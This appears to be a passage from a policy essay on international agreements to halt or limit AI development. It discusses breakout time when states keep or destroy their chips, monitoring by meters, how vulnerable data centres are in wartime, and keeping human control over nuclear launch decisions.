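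A country that had stopped training AI but kept its chips could start again almost at once. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that leading models trained for weeks at a time. On the assumptions in the table, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A developer could save more time by continuing from a partly trained model. A country without enough chips could not restart so quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and a war over Taiwan could cut off everyone's main source of them.

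The time needed for breakout therefore depends heavily on what an agreement does with existing chips. If they stay in service for other work, training could resume within days. Governments could gain time by switching chips off under supervision, or by fitting them with licences that expire unless other parties renew them, though a determined state might bypass the licences. Destroying the chips would delay breakout the longest.

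Even a fast breakout would not always be worthwhile. If meters exposed a forbidden training run within a day or two, a rival with similar chips could resume training too. The first country would gain only a few days, plus however long its rival took to decide. This response is closer to retaliation in kind than anything available against most misuse of AI, but it works only if both sides keep enough chips to respond. A treaty that destroyed the chips would remove this response and make any hidden chips more valuable. The League's committee faced the same problem with gas in 1932.

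In wartime, an enemy could also find and bomb many data centres, because they are large, hot and dependent on a steady supply of power. A government planning a breakout might expect to lose its main sites before it finished training, which would make hidden sites more attractive.

A country could abandon a use limit without taking time to build anything, because the model would already exist, perhaps on military computers, and a new instruction or software update could begin the forbidden use. Lamberth and Scharre consider fitting weapons with devices that report changes to the weapons' software, but warn that an innocent update just before a war could look like a violation. Without such devices, an enemy might learn of a breach only from its effects.

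Limits on use are most likely to last if a government has reason to keep them even when its enemy breaks them. Human control of nuclear launches may be one such limit. A commander who fears that an AI system will misread a radar signal gains nothing by letting it decide whether to launch just because the other side has done so.
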